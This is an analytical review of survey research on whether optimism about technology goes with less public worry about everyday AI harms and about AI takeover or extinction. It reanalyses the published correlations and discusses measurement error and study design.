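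Support for regulation is a poor measure of worry about AI. Technology optimists and sceptics could support AI safety rules equally and still disagree completely about how dangerous AI is.

#### How far to trust the model

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that techno-skepticism affects opinions of AI and not the reverse, partly because AI was not yet prominent enough in public debate to change people's basic values. This assumption was easier to defend in 2021, before ChatGPT, than it is now. The researchers acknowledge that a model with some of the causal arrows reversed could fit the same data equally well.

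The path from perceived benefit to support for use is also less certain than it looks. Removing the paths from perceived benefit raised the explained share of variation in support for use from 47% to 77%. Dropping a predictor can't do that in an ordinary regression, but it can here because the method adjusts all the remaining paths to reproduce the correlations between answers, and the paths from values have to compensate for the missing ones. The researchers advise caution about the explained variation in support for use, and describe the evidence that perceived benefit affects this support as "mild". The weak link between perceived benefit and governance doesn't depend on the answer about use.

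The survey also covered six specific applications of AI, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Older and conservative respondents, who were less supportive of AI in general, were more supportive of autonomous weapons and predictive policing. Techno-skeptics, by contrast, tended to be less supportive whatever the application. But all six applications involve everyday harms or the conduct of war, so we can't tell from these results whether techno-skeptics worry more about AI escaping control.

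### Support and concern in the same survey

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and measured concern about AI separately from support for it. The sample came from an online panel and matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race.

The researchers use "trust in science" to mean something close to technology optimism. They asked respondents to indicate on a seven-point scale whether science lets us overcome almost any problem, or creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. The printed questionnaire has the pessimistic view at 7, but high scores in the results mean trust, so the researchers must have reversed the scale.

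They also measured attitudes to innovation and precaution. For innovation, respondents rated a statement that Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate while planning for any side effects of AI. For precaution, the statement was that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications. Both statements mention AI, so neither measures technology optimism.

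The concern scale averages respondents' concern about eight outcomes: an AI robot recommending cancer treatment, AI threatening one's job, faked recordings in an election, AI scams, over-policing, robots teaching kindergarten children, robots caring for the elderly, and robots becoming sentient or conscious. Only the last resembles AI catastrophe scenarios, and a robot could be conscious without being dangerous.

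The table shows the change in concern, and in support for further development of AI, for each one-point rise in agreement. Concern, support and the three predictors all have seven-point scales. Each coefficient is adjusted for the other two predictors and for experience with AI tools, gender, race, education, income, party and religiosity.

| View | Mentions AI? | Change in concern | Change in support |
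|---|---|---|---|
| Science overcomes problems | No | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | Yes | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| Understand all problems before releasing more AI | Yes | +0.22 | −0.07 |

People who were more optimistic about science were less concerned about AI and more supportive of it. The difference between the two ends of the optimism scale was about 1.0 point in concern and 1.3 points in support.

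A rough conversion makes these results comparable with correlations from other surveys. Dividing a coefficient by its standard error gives a statistic called t, and

partial r = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom)

is the correlation that remains when the other predictors are held constant. For optimism about science this is about −0.16 with concern and 0.21 with support. The published figures are rounded, so each could be off by about 0.04. A plain correlation of −0.16 would put about 45% of the more optimistic half of the public among the more concerned half, so it would be a weak guide to any individual's opinion.

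The adjusted figures probably understate the link, because the model also controls for the two opinions about AI innovation, and optimism about science may reduce concern partly by shaping those opinions.

Agreement with the precaution statement was clearly linked to concern but only slightly to support. Many people who want scientists to understand the problems first seem to be worried about AI without opposing its development. Experience with tools such as ChatGPT was more strongly linked to support (coefficient 0.86) than to concern (−0.26). Treating concern as the opposite of support would therefore be misleading, even before asking about catastrophe.

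Combining the eight outcomes hides any differences between them. Suppose each extra point of optimism went with no change in concern about sentient robots, but 0.19 points less concern about each of the other seven outcomes. The scale would still show a coefficient of about −0.17. The result is good evidence that optimists are less concerned about everyday harms on average, but almost no evidence about sentient robots and none about extinction.

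### Is the link circular?

Mansell and colleagues call technology optimism a "tautological" explanation of support for AI. This criticism contains two separate complaints, that the two concepts overlap and that the explanation is shallow. Even if the concepts are distinct, we still don't know why some people are optimistic about technology.

In the survey by Palm and colleagues, the statement about Silicon Valley, which mentions AI, had a much stronger link with support for AI than optimism about science did (0.38 against 0.22). The two had equally strong links with concern. We would expect this if the Silicon Valley statement partly measures support for developing AI. Other differences between the statements could have the same effect, since one is about companies and the other about science.

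#### What the Toronto data can show

In Mansell and colleagues' own survey of Toronto residents, optimism about AI was linked to right-wing orientation, with a standardised coefficient of 0.158, but optimism about technology was not, with a coefficient of 0.016. This difference suggests that the two are not the same attitude.

One coefficient is statistically significant and the other is not, but that doesn't prove they differ. Separate, randomly assigned groups answered the questions, so we can test the difference directly. The difference is 0.142, with a standard error of about 0.06, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.26. It is probably real, though it could be very small.

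The results by party are less clear. Voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party were less optimistic than average about both technology (−0.21 standard deviations) and AI (−0.22), and Liberal voters were more optimistic about both (0.18 and 0.11). Only Conservative voters clearly fit the idea that people have separate attitudes toward technology and AI. They were less optimistic than average about technology (−0.19) and more optimistic about AI (0.21), but neither figure is distinguishable from zero by itself. With this many groups to compare, a difference in one of them is not very surprising.

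Even if we accept the difference in ideology, it only shows that the two attitudes are not identical. Because no respondent rated both, we can only work out the range in which their correlation lies. If we treat the coefficients as correlations, the formula used earlier for the range of a third correlation gives a maximum of

0.016 × 0.158 + √((1 − 0.016²)(1 − 0.158²)) ≈ 0.99.

The two kinds of optimism could be almost perfectly correlated and still differ this much in their links with ideology. The Toronto data therefore rule out the most extreme version of the circularity objection but almost none of the milder ones.

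Mansell and colleagues also report that each kind of optimism mediates, or accounts for, the link between politics and support for AI. For ideology, I doubt that the survey can show this. The link was only 0.039 in the full sample of 4,589. Only about 620 people answered each optimism question, and with so few people the standard error would be about 0.04, as large as the link. The link would probably have lost statistical significance whatever the researchers controlled for.

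#### Evidence from the size of the link

Comparing correlations gives a better argument that optimism about science and technology does not completely overlap with attitudes to AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, support for AI and support for high-level machine intelligence correlated at 0.61. The Chapman items about robots and AI correlated at 0.68 or more. In the World Values Survey, by contrast, optimism about science and technology correlated with calling AI good at only about 0.10 to 0.33 in the groups where the link was clear.

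Measurement error weakens this argument a little, because single questions measure attitudes imperfectly. If only 60% of the variation in each answer reflected the underlying attitude and the rest was noise, an observed correlation of 0.33 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.33/0.6 = 0.55. That would be a close relationship, but 70% of the variation in one attitude would still be independent of the other.

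In the four religious-traditional countries of the World Values Survey, optimism about science did not clearly predict a good opinion of AI. The link between the two is therefore not true by definition, and where it does appear, it is a finding about those populations.

The complaint about shallowness is harder to answer. AI is a kind of technology, so it is not surprising that people who are optimistic about technology in general tend to like it. The finding helps predict who will support AI and suggests that opinions of AI partly predate it, but it doesn't explain where the optimism comes from. This is a serious problem for explaining what causes support for AI. It is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether optimists worry less about catastrophe, which has an informative answer even if the source of their optimism is unknown.

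The overlap between technology optimism and fear of AI catastrophe depends heavily on how researchers measure optimism. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' techno-skepticism scale works well for studying support for AI, but agreeing that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable" is already close to saying that humans could lose control of it. Someone worried about AI takeover might agree for that reason. The World Values Survey question has less of this problem because it covers only technology's effects so far. A modest link between that question and fear of extinction would be more convincing than a larger one found with the techno-skepticism scale.

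## Studies that ask directly about AI takeover or extinction

A handful of studies have asked people about AI taking over the world, endangering humanity or escaping human control. These studies also measured enjoyment of technology, avoidance of it, confidence in using it, or opinions of AI itself. None used a question like the one in the World Values Survey, on whether science and technology have left the world better off, so their results apply to technology optimists only to the extent that the attitudes they measured resemble optimism.

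### How many people agreed in 2023

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents aged 18 to 65 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that they recruited respondents through Prolific and that most respondents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

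The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned two nationally representative samples of about 1,100 US adults between April and July 2023, gives a different impression. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity can control powerful AI.

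We might expect fewer people to believe in extinction than in a takeover, because extinction is worse, but the results show the opposite. The studies used different samples, and the wording probably matters too. Guingrich and Graziano's statements are about worry, and someone can think a disaster is likely without worrying about it.

Many people also seem to use "likely" loosely. In the Rethink Priorities poll from the same summer, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%. If everyone took "likely" to mean more than 50%, an agreement rate of 48% would put the median close to 50%. Rethink Priorities' 2100 deadline may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

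Agreement with a statement depends partly on how readily a person agrees with statements in general. The two AIMS percentages add up to more than 100, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed with both. Both answers can be true, since people could control AI and still use it to kill everyone. But some of these respondents may simply tend to say yes, which can create a correlation between unrelated attitudes.

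In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found many differences in opinion by age, gender and how often people interact with AI, but they did not report results for technology optimism. The percentages are also from 2023 and are not a reliable guide to current opinion. Americans already saw AI as more of a threat in the spring of 2023 than they had in the first AIMS survey, in late 2021.

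### Enjoying technology

Guingrich and Graziano also gave their respondents the ATI scale. Those with higher scores tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably. The abstract of *P(doom) versus AI optimism* gives the direction of this link but not its size. With 402 people, a correlation of about 0.10 is enough for statistical significance, so the link could be very weak.

"Large-scale impact" covers hopes for AI as well as fears. An enthusiast could have a more favourable view overall because they expect more from AI in medicine, yet still be just as worried about a takeover as anyone else.

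The larger problem is that the ATI scale measures enjoyment of using technology, not optimism about it. A retired farmer who is grateful for vaccines and tractors but hates setting up a new phone would be an optimist with a low ATI score. A programmer who loves taking systems apart but thinks social media has ruined politics could score high without being an optimist. If the programmer fears AI and the farmer doesn't, the person with the higher ATI score is more afraid even though the optimist is less afraid. Enjoyment and optimism probably go together in most people, but the ATI result can't show how closely.

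People who enjoy technology may also be calmer about AI for reasons unrelated to how they think technology affects the world. They have probably used more of it, and familiarity may make it less frightening. In the same study, people who were less neurotic and less lonely also viewed AI more favourably. If anxious people enjoy new gadgets less, anxiety could explain some of the link with ATI.

To test the effect of very brief familiarity, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned some respondents to talk to a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before the survey, while the others went straight to the questions. In their abstract, they report links with personality, social health and ATI, but no effect of the conversation. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, ran a similar experiment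 with 220 people in April 2023. As their title indicates, a short conversation changed "local" sentiments about AI but not "global" ones, which would include beliefs about a takeover.

These experiments could easily have missed a small effect. A study with about 110 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, or 0.28 with 200 per group, and will often miss smaller ones. Ten minutes of using a 2023 chatbot is also a poor proxy for a lifetime of enjoying technology.

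### Avoiding technology and fearing a revolt

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, came closer to measuring techno-skepticism and fear of losing control in the same people. They surveyed 1,151 adults in Türkiye between July and October 2024, through mailing lists, social media and printed questionnaires in schools and community settings. Five statements measured "technophobia", such as "I avoid new technologies whenever possible". Three measured fear of a "cybernetic revolt", such as "AI may one day act against human control". Fear of a revolt averaged 3.03, very near the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

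The article's main text does not report the correlation between technophobia and fear of a revolt, but its other results narrow the range. Uğur and Dursun found that all but one pair of their nine scales were correlated at the 1% significance level, and the exception involves neither of these two scales. With 1,151 people, that requires a correlation of at least 0.08. Their list of the strongest correlations, which goes down to 0.417, does not include this pair. The correlation is probably positive and between 0.08 and 0.42, which could be anywhere from negligible to moderate.

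Even a correlation near the top of the range would need to be interpreted cautiously, because these respondents seem to have agreed with many of the survey's statements. Anxiety about AI correlated at 0.609 with eagerness to learn about it, and fear of surveillance and misuse correlated at 0.459 with confidence in using technology. One possible explanation is that people may want to understand what scares them, but a general habit of agreeing would also produce this pattern. That habit would raise the correlation between technophobia and fear of a revolt as well.

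People who had used AI for six years or more scored 0.6 points higher on fear of an AI revolt than people who had used it for a year or less, but lower on technophobia. Only 55 people had used AI for that long, and neither difference remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It is at least plausible that long-time users like new technology and take the possibility of an AI revolt more seriously.

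Researchers have also linked confidence in using technology to fear of AI. The Attitude Toward Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale includes a statement that AI will destroy humankind, but researchers usually don't analyse that statement separately. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* describes the standard scoring, in which three items form a fear scale and two form an acceptance scale. The fear items include this statement and one about job losses, so someone who expects AI to destroy humankind but not to take many jobs can get the same fear score as someone with the opposite expectations.

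*Beyond the machine*, a survey of trust in AI in Britain and Japan, cites a finding by Montag and colleagues that people who were more confident with technology were less likely to report fear of AI. A greater readiness to trust automation accounted for the link. Such trust could plausibly make confident people worry less about losing control of AI, since it means expecting machines to do what people want. However, confidence with technology and general fear of AI are different from optimism about technology and an expectation of extinction.

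### Fear of the singularity and opinions of AI

Several researchers have compared fear of catastrophe with opinions of AI rather than of technology in general. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 US adults about the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself.

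Seven statements measured fear, including one about AI surpassing human intelligence and becoming "uncontrollable" and one about fear for future generations. Four statements measured feelings about the singularity, such as optimism. Respondents rated their attitude to AI on scales from negative to positive, unfavourable to favourable, bad to good, and dangerous to safe. The table shows the correlations between the three measures, with intervals calculated from the sample size.

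| Measures | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the singularity and favourable attitude to AI | −0.30 | −0.44 to −0.15 |
| Positive feelings about the singularity and favourable attitude to AI | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Fear of the singularity and positive feelings about it | −0.58 | −0.67 to −0.47 |

People who liked AI were only moderately less afraid of the singularity. The average respondent was mildly favourable to AI (4.79 on a seven-point scale) and mildly afraid of the singularity (3.38 on a five-point scale). The attitude measure partly overlaps with fear, because one of its pairs of opposites is "dangerous" and "safe".

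An attitude to AI is not technology optimism, but this correlation can replace the invented figure in the earlier example about optimism and fear. Combined with the links of 0.10 to 0.33 between optimism and calling AI good in the data of Flanders and Nungsari, and again assuming no other route, it puts the correlation between optimism and fear between

0.10 × (−0.30) = −0.03 and 0.33 × (−0.30) ≈ −0.10.

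Even −0.10 would be a weak link. This is a rough guess from two very different samples, and optimism may also be related to fear in other ways.

The sample also calls for caution. Coelho and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 30 previous Prolific studies with a perfect approval record, and 82% of participants placed themselves between the far left and the political centre. The study's closest measures of familiarity with technology were programming skills and use of AI. People without programming skills were slightly more afraid of the singularity (a correlation of 0.14) and people who used AI more were slightly less afraid (−0.11), but with 159 participants, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

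#### Why fear appears to make people like AI

Coelho and colleagues also fitted a structural equation model in which fear and positive feelings predict what people expect from the singularity, and all of these predict their attitude to AI. The total effect on attitude is 0.317 for fear and 0.794 for positive feelings. The positive effect for fear seems to mean that more fearful people like AI more, although the raw correlation between fear and attitude is negative.

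The correlation compares people who fear the singularity with everyone else, while the model compares people who differ in fear but feel equally positive about it. Such people are fairly unusual, because most people who fear the singularity also feel bad about it.

Suppose we try to predict how much frightened people like AI using only their feelings. Fear correlates with feelings at −0.58, and feelings correlate with attitude at 0.57, so we would expect fear and attitude to correlate at −0.58 × 0.57 = −0.33. The actual correlation is −0.30. Frightened people like AI slightly more than their feelings would lead us to expect, so a regression that includes both predictors gives fear a small positive coefficient:

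(−0.30 + 0.33) / (1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.05.

The division adjusts for how little fear varies among people with the same feelings.

Why does the model have 0.317 instead of 0.05? A structural equation model estimates the attitudes behind the answers, after removing random noise in individual questions. Without this noise, fear and feelings are more strongly correlated. If that underlying correlation were −0.78, and the two total effects are standardised, the model would imply a correlation between fear and attitude of

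0.317 + 0.794 × (−0.78) ≈ −0.30,

which matches the raw figure. By the same method, feelings and attitude would correlate at 0.55, also close to the observed 0.57. The positive effect and the negative correlation can therefore describe the same people.

These results don't show that fear of the singularity makes anyone like AI. When two predictors overlap this much, small changes in the data can reverse the sign of a coefficient. For the simple regression above, the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.20, so the scale scores alone don't show whether the coefficient is positive or negative. Two of the structural model's fit measures were excellent, but a third, the root mean square error of approximation, was 0.092, above the usual cutoffs of 0.06 or 0.08.

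Once we hold feelings constant, the remaining fear may also partly reflect a belief that AI will become very powerful, and people who believe this may expect more benefits from it. In the model, the only statistically significant route from fear to a favourable attitude runs through expecting good consequences from the singularity. But the overlap between fear and feelings affects that route too, so this explanation is speculative.

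### ChatGPT as a danger to humanity

Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues found a stronger link in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (2026). They developed a questionnaire about ChatGPT with a group of statements presenting it as a danger to humanity. They tested whether general attitudes to AI, personality, political values and knowledge of AI predicted agreement with those statements.

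The main sample was 472 adults in Serbia, recruited through students and social networks. Their average age was 25, and 72% were women. More negative attitudes to AI predicted seeing ChatGPT as a danger, with standardised coefficients of 0.521 among men and 0.498 among women. Given the sample sizes, the margins of error are roughly ±0.15 for men and ±0.10 for women. In smaller follow-up samples, the coefficients were 0.560 in Serbia (117 people) and 0.457 in Germany (112 people).

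Unsurprisingly, people who dislike AI in general also think badly of a particular AI product, and the two measures probably overlap a lot. These coefficients may be close to the upper limit on how strongly an opinion of AI can predict fear of it. If we use 0.5 instead of the 0.30 from Coelho and colleagues, the implied correlation between technology optimism and fear is still only −0.05 to −0.17.

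Among Serbian women, more positive attitudes to AI predicted slightly *more* agreement that ChatGPT endangers humanity (coefficient 0.117). The coefficient among men was 0.027, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Jovančević and colleagues suggest that people who like AI may know more about ChatGPT, including its risks. But their model holds negative attitudes constant, so the result could arise in the same way as the positive effect of fear in the singularity study. The researchers call these analyses exploratory because they adjusted the model after seeing the data.

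The study has no measure of attitudes to technology in general, but it includes a short test of knowledge about AI. In the German sample, people who knew more were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger (−0.269), after accounting for their attitudes to AI. Neither Serbian sample showed this direct link.

ChatGPT is also only one AI system. Someone may see it as harmless but think a far more advanced system could cause human extinction. Someone else may think ChatGPT endangers humanity because it makes people lazy or spreads false information, but have no view on extinction.

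### Believing that AI is out to control humanity

People may also fear AI because of what they think it is like, regardless of their views on technology in general. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) examined conspiracy beliefs about AI. Five of its statements were about governments or companies using AI against the public, and five were about AI itself, such as that it "intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". Among 300 people recruited through Prolific, the two sets correlated at 0.78, so the researchers combined them. The results therefore can't be used to separate fear of AI from fear of the people who own it.

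People who thought AI could operate without human help were more likely to hold these beliefs (correlation 0.32, 95% interval about 0.21 to 0.42). People who thought the interests of AI and humans are aligned were less likely to hold them (correlation −0.19, 95% interval about −0.30 to −0.08). Thinking that AI was more intelligent than humans was barely related to these beliefs (correlation 0.09).

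The near-zero result for intelligence may reflect two opposing tendencies that largely cancel out. People who rated AI as more intelligent also saw it as more independent (0.42), which was associated with more suspicion. But they were also more likely to think its interests match ours (0.35), which was associated with less suspicion.

The same could happen with technology optimists. They may expect AI to become more capable and independent than sceptics do, but also to act in our interests. A survey could then find almost no link between optimism and fear, even though optimists and sceptics picture AI very differently. Zhao and colleagues did not measure technology optimism, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens.

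Two studies with 400 people each tested the effect of beliefs about AI experimentally, which is rare in this literature. They varied how independent an AI in a shopping or banking scenario was said to be, and how closely its interests matched the user's. Describing the AI as more independent, or its interests as further from the user's, increased conspiracy beliefs. A later study found the same in the United States and China. What people believe about AI's independence and goals therefore affects how suspicious they are of it, at least in the short term.

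Conspiracy beliefs are still an imperfect measure of worry about catastrophe. The statement about collecting information describes something AI is supposedly doing now, on purpose. A person who fears that we will lose control of a future system may well think the statement is nonsense.

### How many studies measured both attitudes

The table lists the studies in this section that asked about takeover, extinction or a similar danger, along with whatever each study measured that comes closest to technology optimism.

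| Study | Nearest measure to technology optimism | Danger | Reported link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | Enjoyment of technology (ATI) | AI taking over the world, among other statements | More enjoyment, more favourable views of AI's impact |
| Uğur and Dursun | Avoidance of new technology | AI acting against human control | Probably positive, between 0.08 and 0.42 |
| Coelho and colleagues | Attitude to AI | Uncontrollable AI after the singularity | −0.30 |
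| Jovančević and colleagues | Attitudes to AI | ChatGPT as a danger to humanity | 0.46 to 0.56 with negative attitudes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Belief that AI's interests match ours | AI, or people using it, controlling humanity | −0.19 |
| Anthis and colleagues | How often people interact with AI | AI causing human extinction | Exploratory group differences |

None of the six studies asked the same people about both general technology optimism and AI catastrophe. Two asked about catastrophe and also measured enjoyment or avoidance of technology, which could serve as a substitute for optimism, but neither used a probability sample. Hedrih reports that Guingrich and Graziano describe their respondents as a representative online US sample, but the respondents came from Prolific, which is an opt-in panel.

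The World Values Survey, by contrast, measures technology optimism well but doesn't ask about an AI catastrophe. Flanders and Nungsari note that people may see AI as different in kind from earlier technologies, partly because it can act autonomously. If they do, good experiences with earlier technologies may make them more favourable to AI in general without making them less afraid of a takeover.

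## Whether the link is the same for everyday harms and for catastrophe

In the US survey by Palm and colleagues, people who were more optimistic about science worried slightly less about everyday harms from AI. Whether optimists also worry less about catastrophe depends on what makes people worry about AI.

### A general feeling or separate beliefs

People may judge everything about AI by a general good or bad feeling about technology. Someone who feels good about technology would then expect fewer lost jobs, fewer scams and a lower chance of extinction. In a related pattern, people who think a technology is risky usually see little benefit in it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* traces this finding to work by Alhakami and Slovic in 1994. The 2015 Chapman survey also fits this explanation, because the people who feared robots taking jobs were mostly the same people who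 feared robots making their own decisions. If a general feeling explains everything, optimism should be linked about equally strongly to every worry.

Fear of catastrophe may instead depend on separate beliefs, such as how powerful AI will become, and optimists may expect more power than skeptics do. Some invented numbers show how this could weaken the link. Suppose, measuring everything in standard deviations, that a rise of 1 in optimism goes with 0.30 less worry about catastrophe among people who agree on how powerful AI will become. Suppose also that a rise of 1 in expected power goes with 0.40 more worry, and that optimism and expected power correlate at 0.30. The correlation between optimism and worry about catastrophe is then

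−0.30 + 0.40 × 0.30 = −0.18.

The full −0.30 would apply to a worry unrelated to AI's power. If optimism's reassuring effect were −0.10 instead of −0.30, the total would be +0.02, and optimists would worry about catastrophe as much as anyone else.

Job loss is an awkward everyday harm to compare with catastrophe, because both depend on how capable AI becomes. An AI has to be good at accounting to replace an accountant, so people who expect powerful AI may worry more about both jobs and extinction. Biased decisions would make a clearer contrast, because even a weak AI can wrongly deny someone a loan.

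### What a fair test needs

To compare the two links, researchers need the same people to rate their worry about everyday AI harms and about catastrophe, preferably on the same response scale, and to answer a question about technology that doesn't mention AI. Researchers can then test whether optimism about technology correlates more strongly with one worry than with the other. Comparing two surveys with different samples, years and wording can't settle the question.

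These two correlations share a variable, optimism, and come from the same people, so chance affects them in similar ways. If a sample happens to include a few unusually cheerful optimists, both links will look stronger than they are. Much of the error cancels out when we subtract one correlation from the other. As long as both links are weak, the standard error of the difference is approximately

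√(2 × (1 − r) / n),

where r is the correlation between the two worries and n is the number of people. (Williams's test is a more exact version.)

Suppose 1,000 people take part, and optimism correlates at −0.25 with worry about everyday harms and at −0.19 with worry about catastrophe. If the two worries correlate at 0.5, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.032 and a margin of error of about ±0.06, so its statistical significance is borderline. If a separate group of 1,000 people answered each question, the margin would be ±0.09. If 2,000 people answered both, it would be about ±0.04, and the difference would be significant.

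### How measurement error can create a difference

A significant difference still might not mean that optimism matters less for catastrophe, because noise in people's answers weakens correlations. How much it weakens them depends on the reliability of each measure, which is the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

Suppose the true correlation between optimism and worry is −0.35 for both everyday harms and catastrophe, and the optimism measure has a reliability of 0.60. Researchers often average several questions about everyday harms, which cancels out some of the noise, so suppose that scale has a reliability of 0.85, while a single question about catastrophe has a reliability of only 0.50. These reliabilities are invented but not unusual.

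| Worry | True r | Reliability of the worry measure | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harms (several questions) | −0.35 | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| Catastrophe (one question) | −0.35 | 0.50 | −0.19 |

These are the same observed correlations as in the example above. In a survey of 2,000 people, the difference between them would be statistically significant even though optimism is equally related to both worries. A larger sample would only make the false conclusion look more certain.

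Noise can also hide a real difference. If the true correlation with worry about catastrophe were −0.45, the correlation measured with the single question would be −0.25, the same as the one measured with the scale for everyday harms.

The best remedy is to ask several questions about catastrophe, as Coelho and colleagues did with their seven statements about the singularity. Three questions with a reliability of 0.50 each would have a combined reliability of 0.75 if their errors were independent, and the observed correlation would be −0.23. Researchers with only one question can estimate its reliability by asking it again a few weeks later, then divide the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. This correction also widens the margin of error. Dividing −0.19 by 0.55 gives back −0.35, but a margin of ±0.06 becomes ±0.11.

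The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which isn't true if some people tend to agree with every statement.

### Job worry in the 2024 General Social Survey

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducts the General Social Survey, which provides some of the best US data on technology optimism and an everyday worry. The 2024 survey was the first to include a module on digital societies, according to the General Social Survey's *What’s New in 2024*. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which writes questions for surveys in many countries, designed the module. ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023) has three statements about technology under the heading "Technological Optimism". It defines technology as all kinds of machinery, equipment, digital devices and software.

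In the unweighted US data, 80% of those who gave an answer agreed with the General Social Survey's statement that technology makes our lives easier (*techesy*), and 76% agreed with its statement that technology provides more opportunities for the next generation (*nextgen1*). People were much more divided on the statement that technology does more harm than good overall (*harmgood1*). Only 41% disagreed, 24% agreed, and the rest were neutral. Many people evidently find technology convenient without being sure that it does more good than harm, so agreeing that it makes life easier is a fairly weak sign of optimism.

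The same respondents rated how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would "take over many of the jobs done by humans" in the next ten years. In *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, a paper in a journal for high school students, Banerjee (2026) analysed the answers of 1,074 people, about 69% of whom were very or somewhat worried.

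Banerjee reports that the odds of being worried were 1.64 times as high among people who agreed that technology provides opportunities as among people who strongly agreed. But this figure is for the statement that technology makes life easier, which is the one used in the analysis script in Banerjee's supplementary materials. The counts confirm this. Banerjee lists 353 people as strongly agreeing, but only 339 people in the whole survey strongly agreed that technology provides opportunities. The results below use the corrected label.

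| "Technology makes our lives easier" | Worried about AI taking jobs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 59% | 52–65% |
| Agree | 73% | 67–78% |
| Neither | 76% | 64–85% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 87% | not estimated (35 people) |

Most people who strongly agreed were still worried. Scoring the four answers from 1 to 4 gives a correlation of about −0.15 between agreement and worry. Banerjee reduced the five-point worry question to "worried" or "not worried", which loses information. If worry follows a bell-shaped distribution, the correlation without that loss would be about −0.20. That is close to the −0.16 between optimism about science and everyday concerns in the survey by Palm and colleagues, although their figure is adjusted.

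The odds ratio of 1.64 is also adjusted, and its 95% interval is wide, from 1.07 to 2.52. Without adjustment it would be about 1.9. Banerjee's model adjusts for age, sex, race and education, and also for whether people think technology does more harm than good and how comfortable they would be with a driverless car or a robot surgeon. These attitudes overlap with technology optimism, so adjusting for them probably removes part of the link. Banerjee also left out people who never use the internet, who may be among the most skeptical about technology.

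The script also reverses the labels for "more harm than good", so people who strongly agreed appear as strongly disagreeing. With the labels corrected, people who thought technology was harmful seem to have been somewhat more worried about jobs, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish a link.

People who used the internet more were more worried about jobs, with the odds of worry rising by 26% for each step on a six-point scale of internet use (95% interval 2% to 54%). If heavy users also like technology more, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a general good feeling about technology lowers every worry. Heavy users may have a better idea of what AI can do, or they may just read more alarming news about it.

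The survey can't show whether the link extends to catastrophe. The General Social Survey's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists only two other questions about AI in the digital societies module, on driverless cars and medical robots. Worry about jobs has probably changed since 2024. In June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose only from 58% to 63%. Young adults were the least worried age group in Banerjee's analysis, so different people may now account for any link with optimism.

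### Seventy-one possible futures in Germany

In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, each of the 1,100 respondents rated 15 statements, randomly chosen from a set of 71, for likelihood, personal risk and usefulness. The set covered both everyday harms and catastrophe. The table shows average ratings for some of the statements, on a scale from −100% to +100%.

| In ten years, AI... | Expected | Risk | Benefit |
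|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68% | +68% | −27% |
| destroys many jobs | +46% | +49% | −14% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18% | +57% | −24% |
| destroys humanity | −20% | +42% | −29% |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18% | +49% | +5% |

On average, respondents rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less risky than the destruction of many jobs. This makes little sense if "risk" means how bad the outcome would be, so many people were probably also thinking about how likely it was. Respondents rated AI becoming more intelligent than humans as about as risky as the destruction of many jobs, but also as slightly useful.

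The survey's closest measure to technology optimism was technology readiness, a person's tendency to embrace new technologies and use them effectively. This reflects enthusiasm and skill more than a belief that technology improves the world. Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings across the 15 statements and correlated the averages with readiness. People with higher readiness tended to see more benefit (correlation 0.23) and less risk (−0.15).

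The test for two correlations that share a variable can show whether readiness is really more closely linked to benefit than to risk. To compare the strengths, we first reverse the risk ratings, so that the correlations are 0.23 and 0.15. Perceived benefit and perceived risk correlated at −0.64 across people, so the standard error is

√(2 × (1 − 0.64) / 1,100) ≈ 0.026.

The difference is 0.08, with a margin of error of ±0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Measurement error is also unlikely to explain all of it, because the risk ratings would have to be less than half as reliable as the benefit ratings, even though the same people gave both for the same 15 statements. Readiness therefore seems to predict how much good people see in AI better than it predicts how much danger they see.

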